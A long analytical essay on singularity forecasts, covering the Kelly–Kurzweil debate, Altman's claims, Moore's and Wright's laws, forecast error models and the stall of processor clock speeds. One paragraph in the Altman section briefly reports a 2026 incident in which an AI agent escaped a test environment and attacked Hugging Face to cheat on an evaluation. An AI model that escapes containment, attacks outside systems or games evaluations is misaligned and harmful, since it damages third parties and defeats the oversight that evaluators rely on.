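Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, used the moving knee to argue against the singularity itself in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay on his blog The Technium. He argued that if the singularity is the place where the curve looks vertical, then it is near at every date, because any exponential looks vertical at the end of the chart. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin (who in fact died in 1790) could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was near. Kelly later added a set of drawings by Philip Winston, in which a curve appears to go vertical after thirty years. When Winston plots another ten years, the old peak becomes part of the flat section. With two-year doublings, it would be about 3 percent of the new height.

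Kelly also relied on much weaker evidence, a chart from Kurzweil's book. It shows major events in biological and technological history arriving at shorter and shorter intervals, with both axes logarithmic. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its line to the present and found that the singularity was already due. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, correctly called the extension invalid. The time axis counts years before the present, and a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the line points at "now" largely because the chart measures time from now. Kelly also mistook the chart's straight line for exponential growth, which appears as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Kurzweil added that a forecaster may extend even that kind of line only after checking that new methods are available to keep growth from saturating.

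Kelly's main argument doesn't need the chart, because the proof about shifts in time is enough to support it. Kurzweil accepted this, writing that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and agreeing that the singularity is not a discrete event. His reply is dated 3 May 2006, ten days before Hofstadter raised the point at Stanford that an exponential has no knee, so by then the two men had no mathematical disagreement left to settle.

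Kurzweil replaced the knee, a claim about the shape of a curve, with a claim about the limits of foresight. He compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary that light inside cannot escape. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, but an observer outside cannot see past it. Similarly, he wrote, people can reason about life after the singularity but will find it hard to see that far because the change is so profound.

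The black hole metaphor fits rather badly. A black hole's mass fixes the size of its horizon, whereas the limit of foresight depends on who is looking and when. A person in 2015 could foresee far more about 2020 than a person in 1990 could. If the singularity is simply the time beyond which forecasts fail, it recedes as people approach it, and Kelly's phrase "traveling mirage" describes it well.

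Physics also gives some support to a different objection in Kelly's essay, that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. Kelly imagined a caveman trying to convince his friends around the fire that they had all started talking. According to general relativity, someone who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole likewise notices nothing special at the crossing.

When Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later, he added that the singularity is an "ongoing illusion" which is always near and never comes. But even if it always seems near, it could still come. He seems to have softened his position since. A reader argued that the real question was whether new structures emerge that reorganise everything beneath them, rather than how fast growth is. In a newsletter reply that appears to be his own, Kelly agreed, admitted confusing the two, and conceded that such a "phase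 transition" could come any day.

### A threshold instead of a knee

A story from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, shows how an event can have a definite date on a curve with no knee. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover its pond on day 30, killing everything else in the water. It covers 3 percent of the pond on day 25 and half on day 29. Its daily growth rate is the same throughout. The date comes from the size of the pond, which can be measured separately.

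If C is the threshold, the date is

t = T · log₂(C / y₀)

C and y₀ have the same unit, so the unit cancels, and counting lilies by the leaf or by the square metre gives the same day. A threshold can therefore provide a date, which a knee cannot, and this is the best defence of what Kurzweil wanted to say.

He makes this defence himself in his reply to Kelly, using the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million to 80 million along an identical-looking curve, and the consequences were far greater. Mark, a reader of the 2005 blog post, had similarly suggested that the knee is the point where a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives.

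Both were right that a smoothly growing quantity can have abrupt effects, but they chose their thresholds after the fact. Nobody in 1985 could have used a count of nodes to predict how many the network would need before the public noticed it, because that also depended on the invention of the Web, cheap modems and the rules on commercial traffic. Mark conceded that a knee of this sort "eludes formalism" and is a shaky basis for prediction.

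For machine intelligence, Kurzweil did name a threshold in advance, the computing power of a human brain. He put it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the top of the range given by four estimation methods. These estimates come from simulations of particular brain regions, which Kurzweil scaled up to the whole brain, and not from the trend in computing. A reader could therefore accept his entire price-performance curve and still reject the threshold.

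Kurzweil's date depends on the logarithm of the estimate, so a hundredfold error changes it only slightly. A mistake shared by all four estimates could change it much more. They all assume that a machine can reproduce what a brain region does without imitating the chemistry inside each cell. If that were wrong, and the true figure were a million times higher, reaching it would take twenty more doublings, or almost 27 years at the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil gave in 2024.

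Reaching the threshold must also have a consequence. When the lily reaches the edge of the pond, the fish die, but a computer that matches the brain in calculations per second does nothing remarkable without suitable software. Kurzweil expected reverse-engineering of the brain to provide that software, and in his reply to Kelly he estimated that the design information in the genome compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes. That argument also does not depend on the shape of the computing curve.

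Kelly's essay may offer a better threshold. He distinguishes minds that can imagine another intelligence but cannot build one, minds that can build an equal but nothing much smarter, and minds that can build a smarter mind which can then do the same. He points out that people only assume humans belong to the last group. Kurzweil answered that humans had already modelled parts of their own brains, and that chimpanzees cannot do the same because they lack, among other things, a thumb suited to making tools. Neither man had much evidence. But if machines did start to design better machines on their own, the growth rate itself could change, which would appear as a bend on a logarithmic chart. The date of that bend would not depend on the choice of units.

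Such a bend can appear even when each component grows at a constant rate. Another commenter on the 2005 post offered the function e^(2x) − e^x, which has a lowest point at x = −ln 2 whatever the vertical unit. The proof does not apply to it because it combines two exponentials with different doubling times. The same can happen in an economy. Suppose that ordinary industry produces 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, while an automated sector produces 0.1 and doubles every year. Total output grows by 2.1 percent in the first year and by 31 percent in the tenth, and the automated sector overtakes the rest early in the eleventh. The total has a knee even though neither sector does. To predict it, a forecaster would have to measure the automated sector separately and have some reason to think that it will not saturate first.

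Because an exponential curve has no knee, one cannot infer from how steep a chart looks that the present is a special time. The sentence in Kurzweil's 2005 book encourages that inference, but his estimates of growth rates and the dates he derives from thresholds do not depend on it and must be judged on other evidence.

The argument against the knee works only if the curve really is exponential, so sceptics who use it grant most of what Kurzweil wants to establish. An S-curve does have special points, such as the midpoint, where absolute growth is fastest, and the physicist Theodore Modis reads the knee as a feature of an S-curve. A hyperbolic curve also has a special date, when it becomes infinite.

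### Sam Altman's smooth curve

Twenty years ago, the people who pointed out that an exponential curve looks the same from every point were mostly critics of the singularity. Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, now uses the same property in *The Gentle Singularity* to reassure people that the singularity will be bearable. He writes that technological progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He expects people to adapt as they go and each wonder to soon become routine.

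Altman describes an exponential correctly, but his description is no reason to feel reassured. The lily also grows along one smooth curve, and half the pond is still open the day before the lily covers it. Kurzweil's Arpanet example is a problem for Altman's argument as well as Kelly's, because identical stretches of the curve had very different consequences.

Altman's essay also makes claims that go beyond a single exponential. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and a takeoff is the same idea as a knee. He later considers what would happen if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a doubling time of one year would shrink to about five weeks. The curve could stay smooth if the change came gradually, but it would no longer be exponential, and how the past felt would be a poor guide to how the future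 will feel.

Altman has since given different accounts of how close the singularity is. In 2025 he had, in a sense, placed it in the past, but in July 2026 he told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). It would be unfair to treat these casual remarks as measurements, but it is hard to say which of them is wrong because, as Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, as saying that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity". That description would fit any point on an exponential curve, because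 the curve always rises far higher later.

Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Altman expects a gradual transformation and Kurzweil an unmistakable break. This contrast is too sharp, because Kurzweil had agreed with Kelly in 2006 that no single event marks the singularity. More usefully, the article reports a criterion that is open to dispute but can be checked against events. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, which some people took as a sign that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. By his criterion, humans would have to lose control of an AI that also set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas this agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

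In his December interview, Altman proposed that governments limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". This threshold is close to the event horizon Kurzweil forecasts, except that Altman would have people stop short of it. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too. To enforce it, a government would have to measure how far a model's abilities exceed what people can understand, and charts of exponential growth do not measure that.

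## Moore's law compared with other technologies

Moore's law began as a forecast for only ten years. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, based it on manufacturing cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). An integrated circuit holds many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Adding components to a chip spreads the price of its package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore assumed the doubling would continue and got 65,000 components by 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change within ten years.

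### From one year to two

The forecast held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the sources of the growth. The most complex chips had gained a factor of about 65,000 since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, for a combined factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", such as squeezing out the unused space between components. The densest memory chip of 1975 had almost no unused space left, so he expected cleverness to add another factor of four at most. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

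Without the contribution from cleverness, growth by a factor of 640 in sixteen years means a doubling every 21 months. Twenty years later, Moore (1995) found in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that growth had followed this slower line very closely. The slowdown had also come at once, several years earlier than he predicted. He had forecast a later slowdown because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was about to release bigger memory chips of the same dense type. But stray particles from the packaging corrupted their data, and Intel never sold them. Moore's forecast would have been more accurate if he had ignored this inside knowledge and trusted his analysis of the causes. That analysis is a good example of what Popper wanted from an explained trend, because Moore identified the conditions behind the growth, saw that one was about to fail and changed his forecast.

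By 1995, Moore said, his name had become attached to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on a logarithmic plot. People even used it for processor clock speed, which stopped growing in the 2000s. Kurzweil's forecast needs computation to get cheaper, and a chip can gain transistors without that happening. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, connects the two quantities:

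cost per component = (processing cost per area × area of the chip) / components on the chip

Flamm points out that putting more components on a chip does not necessarily lower the cost per component, because the chip could also be much larger. For memory chips, he assumes that the number of components quadrupled every three years. Finer lines halved the area of each component in that time, so the chip should have doubled in area. At a constant processing cost per area, the cost per component would then fall by half in three years, or 21 percent a year. Actual prices fell faster, by about 30 percent a year between 1974 and 1995, largely because designers began to build memory cells in three dimensions and chip area grew by a factor of only 1.4 per generation.

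| Quantity | Source and period | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | Moore's forecast for 1965–1975 | Doubles every year |
| Components on the most complex chips | Moore's 1975 forecast | Doubles every two years |
| Capacity of a memory chip | Industry practice, according to Flamm | Doubles every 18 months |
| Price of equivalent memory | Flamm, 1974–1995 | Halves about every two years |

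### Roadmaps and researchers

Flamm found no physical reason for any of these rates. He suggests that chip makers kept to Moore's timetable through the 1980s because each expected its competitors to do the same, which made the timetable self-fulfilling. In 1992 the American industry wrote the timetable into its first national technology roadmap, which set out the new tools and materials the next generations of chips would require, when suppliers had to deliver them, and which missing pieces could delay the whole industry.

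New generations of manufacturing technology had been arriving every three years. Sematech, the industry's research consortium, made a faster pace one of its goals, and the next generation came a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap. The 1997 roadmap planned for a new generation every two years. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much the planning contributed, since competition from Korea and Taiwan was also increasing. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, presents Moore's law as a deliberate management tool. Intel could not keep up the pace unless other companies developed the machines and materials it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps.

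If Moore's law depends on companies believing in it, it is a different kind of regularity from gravity, which operates whatever anyone believes. But companies' belief cannot make a physically impossible chip work. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* argues that exponential improvement lies in the technology itself, because solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing show it too. Both explanations could be partly right. The technology may have made decades of improvement possible, while roadmaps may have determined how quickly the industry achieved it.

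The industry also had to do far more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the total research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers by the wage of skilled workers to calculate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose by 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning.

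The estimated fall in research productivity ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26, depending on how much of the research at companies such as IBM and Samsung counts as chip research. Missing a lot of early research would make the estimate too high, so Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild. The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, a researcher in 2014 was over 100,000 times as productive as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentage growth is still the right measure for anyone extending an exponential trend.

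The finding is a problem for Kurzweil's feedback argument. His equations multiply the growth of knowledge by spending, so 18 times the effort should have made the doubling time much shorter, but it stayed at about two years. Better computers surely helped engineers design chips, but the work got harder fast enough to offset both that help and the extra spending.

Bloom's figures also give a rough idea of what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose that each gain in transistor numbers makes the next one harder, by just enough to explain the fall in productivity. Starting from growth of 35 percent a year, constant effort would then give a growth rate after t years of

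g(t) = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068 · t)

After about fifteen years, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four, and after about twenty-nine years it would reach six. Chips would keep improving, but no longer exponentially.

In 1995, Moore argued that the chip industry's growth had to slow for economic reasons. A production tool had cost about $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He calculated that if the trend continued, the industry's revenue would rise from 0.1 percent of world output in 1986 to 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and 100 percent by the middle of the century. Growth did slow, and chip sales in 2024 were still well under 1 percent of world output.

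Moore's law holds as long as research keeps growing and physics still allows smaller components. One could state this as a conditional law, but half a century of data from a single industry can hardly test it, especially as both conditions have been weakening together. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the social resilience of science, notes that the effects of physical limits and rising costs are hard to separate in this case.

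### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers are still fitting more transistors on their chips, though more slowly. Nvidia's leading AI processor went from 54 billion transistors in 2020 to 208 billion in 2024, close to a doubling every two years. But the newer processor consists of two large chips joined together, and the number of transistors per unit of area only about doubled in those four years.

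The cost per transistor has not fallen since the "28-nanometre" generation of 2012, according to data from Milind Shah, a Google engineer, reported by the website Live in the Future. (Such names now label manufacturing generations and do not give the size of anything on the chip.) Whether the cost is now rising depends largely on what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, charges for a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips.

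Design & Reuse, citing media reports, put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at $30,000 or more, at least 50 percent above the previous generation. PhoneArena reported an increase of only 10 to 20 percent. Live in the Future estimates that the new generation fits about 23 percent more transistors. The cost per transistor would then rise by 22 percent if the wafer price rose by 50 percent, but fall by 2 to 11 percent if PhoneArena's figures are right. Even an 11 percent fall is far short of the old rate of decline, about 30 percent a year.

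Estimates for the following generation, A16, suggest that the cost per transistor will rise. Shilov's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports rumours of another 50 percent price rise. A reader calculated that, with the advertised density gain of 7 to 10 percent, each transistor would cost 36 to 40 percent more. In the cost model from Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 in the 5-nanometre generation and about $11 in A16. All these figures are rough because they rest on rumoured prices or private models. Computation can still get cheaper if designers make better use of each transistor, but the fall in cost per transistor seems to have stalled well before the growth in transistor counts did.

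### Wright's law and the test on 62 technologies

The history of one industry cannot show whether steady exponential improvement is normal. Researchers have therefore compared many technologies, using a general version of Moore's law in which the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage a year:

cost = a · e^(−m·t)

Its main rival is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many the industry has already built. If x is cumulative production, Wright's law is

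cost = b · x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. If the generalised Moore's law is right, someone who wants cheap solar panels can wait for them, but if Wright's law is right, somebody has to build panels first, and a government can bring the price down sooner by ordering more.

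In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four variants on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data on each one's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. The researchers chose a past year, fitted each law only to data from before it, forecast the later costs and recorded the errors. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to all the data. One variant, which combined calendar time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

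Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though slightly worse over long periods. The size of the errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the forecasting rule. Computer hardware improved faster than other products but followed the same kind of curve. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

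The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart. If costs fall exponentially at a rate m while cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, costs also follow Wright's law, with exponent w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth of production in almost every case. Solar panels, for example, got about 10 percent cheaper a year while production doubled about every three years. Both laws describe this equally well, Moore's as a 10 percent fall per year and Wright's as a 26 percent fall per doubling of production.

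Moore's law and Wright's law would make different predictions if production stopped growing. If solar factories held their yearly output constant from now on, Moore's law would still predict the next 26 percent fall in cost after three years. Wright's law would predict it after 4.3 years, the following one after another 8.7 years, and the third after 17 more. The data of Nagy and colleagues contain hardly any such cases.

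Even when production rises as costs fall, the falling costs may be causing the rise in production, because cheaper goods sell better. Studying the Second World War helps avoid this problem, because governments ordered weapons for reasons other than their price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of wartime production by François Lafond and colleagues, who found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Effort therefore matters, but Wright's law probably overstates its effect.

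### A random walk with drift

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work this out by treating each technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. After a shock, costs do not return to the old trend line but continue from wherever the shock left them. To forecast, one starts from the latest cost and applies the average of the last m yearly changes. Apart from a small correction, the error τ years ahead has the variance

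K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift from limited data, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast period is longer than the period the data cover.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good years tend to cluster together, as do bad years. When they added a parameter for this, θ, and set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly all horizons. They chose that value to fit these same errors, which makes the match less impressive, although a single value had to fit all twenty horizons. Beyond eleven years,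 progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

The choice of technologies is the main weakness of this evidence. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost was rising by more than 10 percent a year. They had good reason to leave these out of a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement from the complete data, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Both teams also used whatever data they could find. People seldom compile decades of prices for a product that stalled early and disappeared, so failed technologies are probably under-represented.

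Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis pushed up the cost of their raw materials. Some of the series do include long interruptions, such as the one in the early 2000s when solar panels strayed far from their trend. Farmer and Lafond also found similar results when they left out parts of the data, but that test cannot correct for records that nobody kept.

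Singh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by covering 97 percent of American patents, which they sort into 1,757 fields. They estimate each field's yearly improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network, and get rates between 1.9 and 228.8 percent. However, they calibrated their method on 30 technologies with good performance data, and it assumes exponential improvement, so it can suggest how fast a field is improving but not whether it has stalled.

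### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond apply their model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The data give μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33. With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation of the forecast is

K · √(A / (1 + θ²)), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead, A is 13.8 and the standard deviation is 0.47; for twenty years ahead, they are 82.9 and 1.16. The standard deviations are in logarithms, so the 95 percent band runs from the central forecast divided by some factor to the central forecast multiplied by that factor.

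| Year | Central forecast per watt (2013 dollars) | 95 percent band | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 2.5 |
| 2033 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.07 | 9.6 |

The band for 2033 includes prices above the 2013 level, although the chance of that is only about 4 percent under the model. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, so the price had already reached the central forecast for 2033. It was still inside the band for 2024, which runs from 6 cents to $1.24.

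The model does much worse with transistors. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of transistors fell by almost 40 percent a year, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. On those figures, ten years without any fall would lie more than four standard deviations from the forecast, which should practically never happen. If Shah's data are right, it has happened since 2012. The comparison is loose because the two datasets do not measure exactly the same transistors, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain. A random walk with a constant drift cannot represent a technology that reaches a limit.

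The tests support a modest statistical law. When a technology has been getting cheaper for years, its cost will usually keep falling at a similar average rate for another decade or so, and forecasters can calculate the typical size of their errors. The law describes a population of technologies, which provides the repetition that Popper found missing in history. For a single technology, it gives odds for the next decade but does not guarantee that the trend will last. Forecasters have to estimate the average rate from that technology's own past because no theory supplies it.

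In 2005, Kurzweil forecast forty years ahead, twice as far as the longest forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's test. Even if the price of computing behaved like their transistor prices and never met a limit, the 95 percent band after forty years would run from about 1/350 of the forecast price to 350 times that price. A given price could arrive roughly twelve years earlier or later than the trend line indicates.

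## Processor clock speed, an exponential that stopped

Processor clock speed met a limit in 2004, the year before Kurzweil plotted it in a book as one of many exponential trends. A processor works in time with a regular electrical signal, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. A megahertz (MHz) is a million ticks per second, and a gigahertz (GHz) is a billion.

### From 1 MHz to 3.8 GHz

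Motorola's 6800 processor ran at 1 MHz in 1974, its 68000 at up to 8 MHz in 1979, and Intel's 286 at 12.5 MHz soon after its release in 1982, according to Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015). Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* gives speeds rising from 60 MHz in 1993 to 3,800 MHz in 2005, a 63-fold increase in twelve years. Clock speed doubled every two years in that period, compared with about every 2.6 years from 1974 to 2005.

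Intel reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, a month after it cancelled a 4 GHz version of the same processor. In 2006 it replaced the whole line with processors that ran below 3 GHz. The fastest desktop processor it had sold by the end of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. That was a gain of 63 percent in twenty years, compared with a 63-fold gain in the twelve years before. Hobbyists using extreme cooling pushed an Intel chip to 9.008 GHz in late 2022, according to *Clock rate*. If speeds had kept doubling every two years after 2004, a processor made in 2026 would run at about 7,800 GHz.

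Kurzweil took his forecast of clock speed from the semiconductor industry's own plan. The source note for his chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, lists measured speeds for 1976 to 1999. For 2001 to 2016 it cites the 2002 update of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the worldwide successor to the American roadmap of 1992.

The roadmap's 2001 edition projected that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 28.8 GHz in 2016, according to Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), a lecture by the engineer who chaired the roadmap's design group. In June 2001 Intel predicted an even faster rise, announcing that its new transistors would allow processors "approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007 (Intel 2001). Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* later reported that the company expected to ship chips of 10 to 20 GHz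 by the end of the decade.

In 2007 the industry cut its planned growth in clock speed from 17 to 8 percent a year (ITRS, *Executive Summary*, 2007), but even 8 percent turned out to be far too high.

| Year | Planned in 2001 | Planned in 2007 | Fastest desktop processor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | – | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 3.9 GHz |
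| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 5.0 GHz |
| 2022 | – | 14.3 GHz | 5.8 GHz |

The 2001 plan was within about 5 percent of the truth three years ahead and nearly six times too high fifteen years ahead.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974 why smaller transistors could run faster without making a chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses by switching is roughly

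P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of what it was, so that twice as many transistors fit on the same area. The capacitance falls to 0.7. Signals have less far to travel, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. If the engineers also lower the voltage to 0.7, V² falls by half, and each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half, of its former power. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same heat. This is Dennard scaling, and while it lasts a faster chip needs no better cooling.

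If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from every square centimetre doubles with each generation.

The industry had never followed Dennard's recipe strictly. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), voltage had fallen by only 15% in each generation, while clock speed had doubled. By the formula above, the heat per square centimetre was doubling too. Chip makers could tolerate this for a while because early processors ran cool. Intel's first Pentium used about 15 watts, whereas its 3.8 GHz successor used 115, close to the most heat a fan in an ordinary computer could remove.

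Faster transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4 in each doubling of clock speed. Designers got the other factor of 1.4 by having the processor do less work in each clock cycle. In the chip generation of about 1999, a signal had to pass through the equivalent of 32 standard logic gates per cycle, and in the next generation it had to pass through 26. The practical minimum was 14 to 16, so this method could raise clock speed by less than another factor of two.

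The voltage could not keep falling because transistors leak. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold, or the switch becomes slow. But some electrons get across even when the switch is off, because heat gives a few of them enough energy, and making transistors smaller does not lower their temperature. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt raises this leakage about tenfold.

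Under the 2001 plan, according to tables in Kahng's lecture, the supply voltage was to fall from 1.2 volts to 0.4 between 2001 and 2016, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts to 0.003. Because a transistor with such a low threshold barely switches off, its leakage current in the off state would rise a thousandfold.

In 2007 the industry doubled its planned voltage for 2016, from 0.4 volts to 0.8, which quadruples the energy of every switching operation. It also assumed that no affordable chip could use more than about 200 watts. Clock speed could not keep rising as it had within that power limit, because voltage was no longer falling as planned.

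Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. ITRS had explained in 2001 that two cores at half the clock speed and half the voltage can do the same work as a single core with a quarter of the switching power.

### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

Could anyone have seen the limit coming from the speeds alone? Suppose, to begin with, that clock speed had followed a logistic curve. Let K be its ceiling and E the exponential that it follows at the start. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

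1/y = 1/E + 1/K

Multiplying by y and moving one term across gives

(E − y) / E = y / K

The left side is the logistic's shortfall below the exponential, as a share of the exponential. The right side is the share of its ceiling that the logistic has reached. A logistic at 1 percent of its ceiling is therefore 1 percent below the matching exponential, and one at 20 percent is 20 percent below. At 20 percent, the logistic has less than a factor of five left to grow, or about 2.3 doublings.

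While E is small compared with K, the term 1/K hardly affects the sum. Early data therefore show the growth rate of E but almost nothing about the ceiling, K. In the following example, the exponential starts at 60 MHz in 1993 and doubles every two years, and the two logistic curves have ceilings of 10,000 and 100,000 MHz. All speeds are in MHz.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 100,000 |
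|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1995 | 120 | 119 | 120 |
| 1997 | 240 | 234 | 239 |
| 1999 | 480 | 458 | 478 |
| 2001 | 960 | 876 | 951 |
| 2003 | 1,920 | 1,611 | 1,884 |
| 2005 | 3,840 | 2,775 | 3,698 |
| 2015 | 122,880 | 9,247 | 55,133 |

In 1999 the two logistic curves differ by 4 percent, and the clock speeds of real processors deviated from any smooth trend by far more than that. By 2015 one curve is six times as high as the other.

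Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, tabulates the same gap but measures it relative to the S-curve, which makes it slightly larger. It is 15 percent when the curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling, and he expects most readers to find a gap of that size unmistakable. His example of American oil suggests that the gap can take longer to become clear. An exponential fit cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, although production had by then reached around 20 percent of his estimated ceiling. This is partly because a slightly lower growth rate can keep a fitted exponential closer to the S-curve.

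A high correlation on a logarithmic plot does not prove that growth is exponential either. Modis criticizes Kurzweil for relying on correlation, and points out that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one correlate perfectly. For the curve with the 10 GHz ceiling, a straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale to the seven values from 1993 to 2005 accounts for 99.86 percent of the variation (r² = 0.9986). Extended to 2015, the line gives 76 GHz, about eight times the curve's true value.

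This is because r² compares how far the points fall from the line with the total rise in the data. Over those twelve years the curve rises almost fiftyfold, so a bend of 20 or 30 percent barely lowers r². Plotting each point's distance from the line shows the bend more clearly, because the distances form an arch, with the middle points above the line and the end points below it. But this can only detect a bend that has already begun, and scatter in the data may hide it even then.

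### A break rather than a bend

Processor clock speeds did not follow a logistic curve. A logistic curve that starts by doubling every two years takes nearly thirteen years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, and its percentage growth rate has fallen by half at the halfway point. If the ceiling was around 4 GHz, Intel reached the halfway point, 2 GHz, in August 2001. But its fastest processor had gone from 800 MHz to 2 GHz in the previous twenty months, a rate of doubling about every fifteen months, which was much faster than the long-run pace.

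Raising the logistic curve's ceiling improves the fit slightly for 2001 but makes it much worse for the following years. With a ceiling of 6.2 GHz, a curve that passes through 3.8 GHz in 2004 would have passed 5.5 GHz by about 2009, but desktop processors did not do so until 2022.

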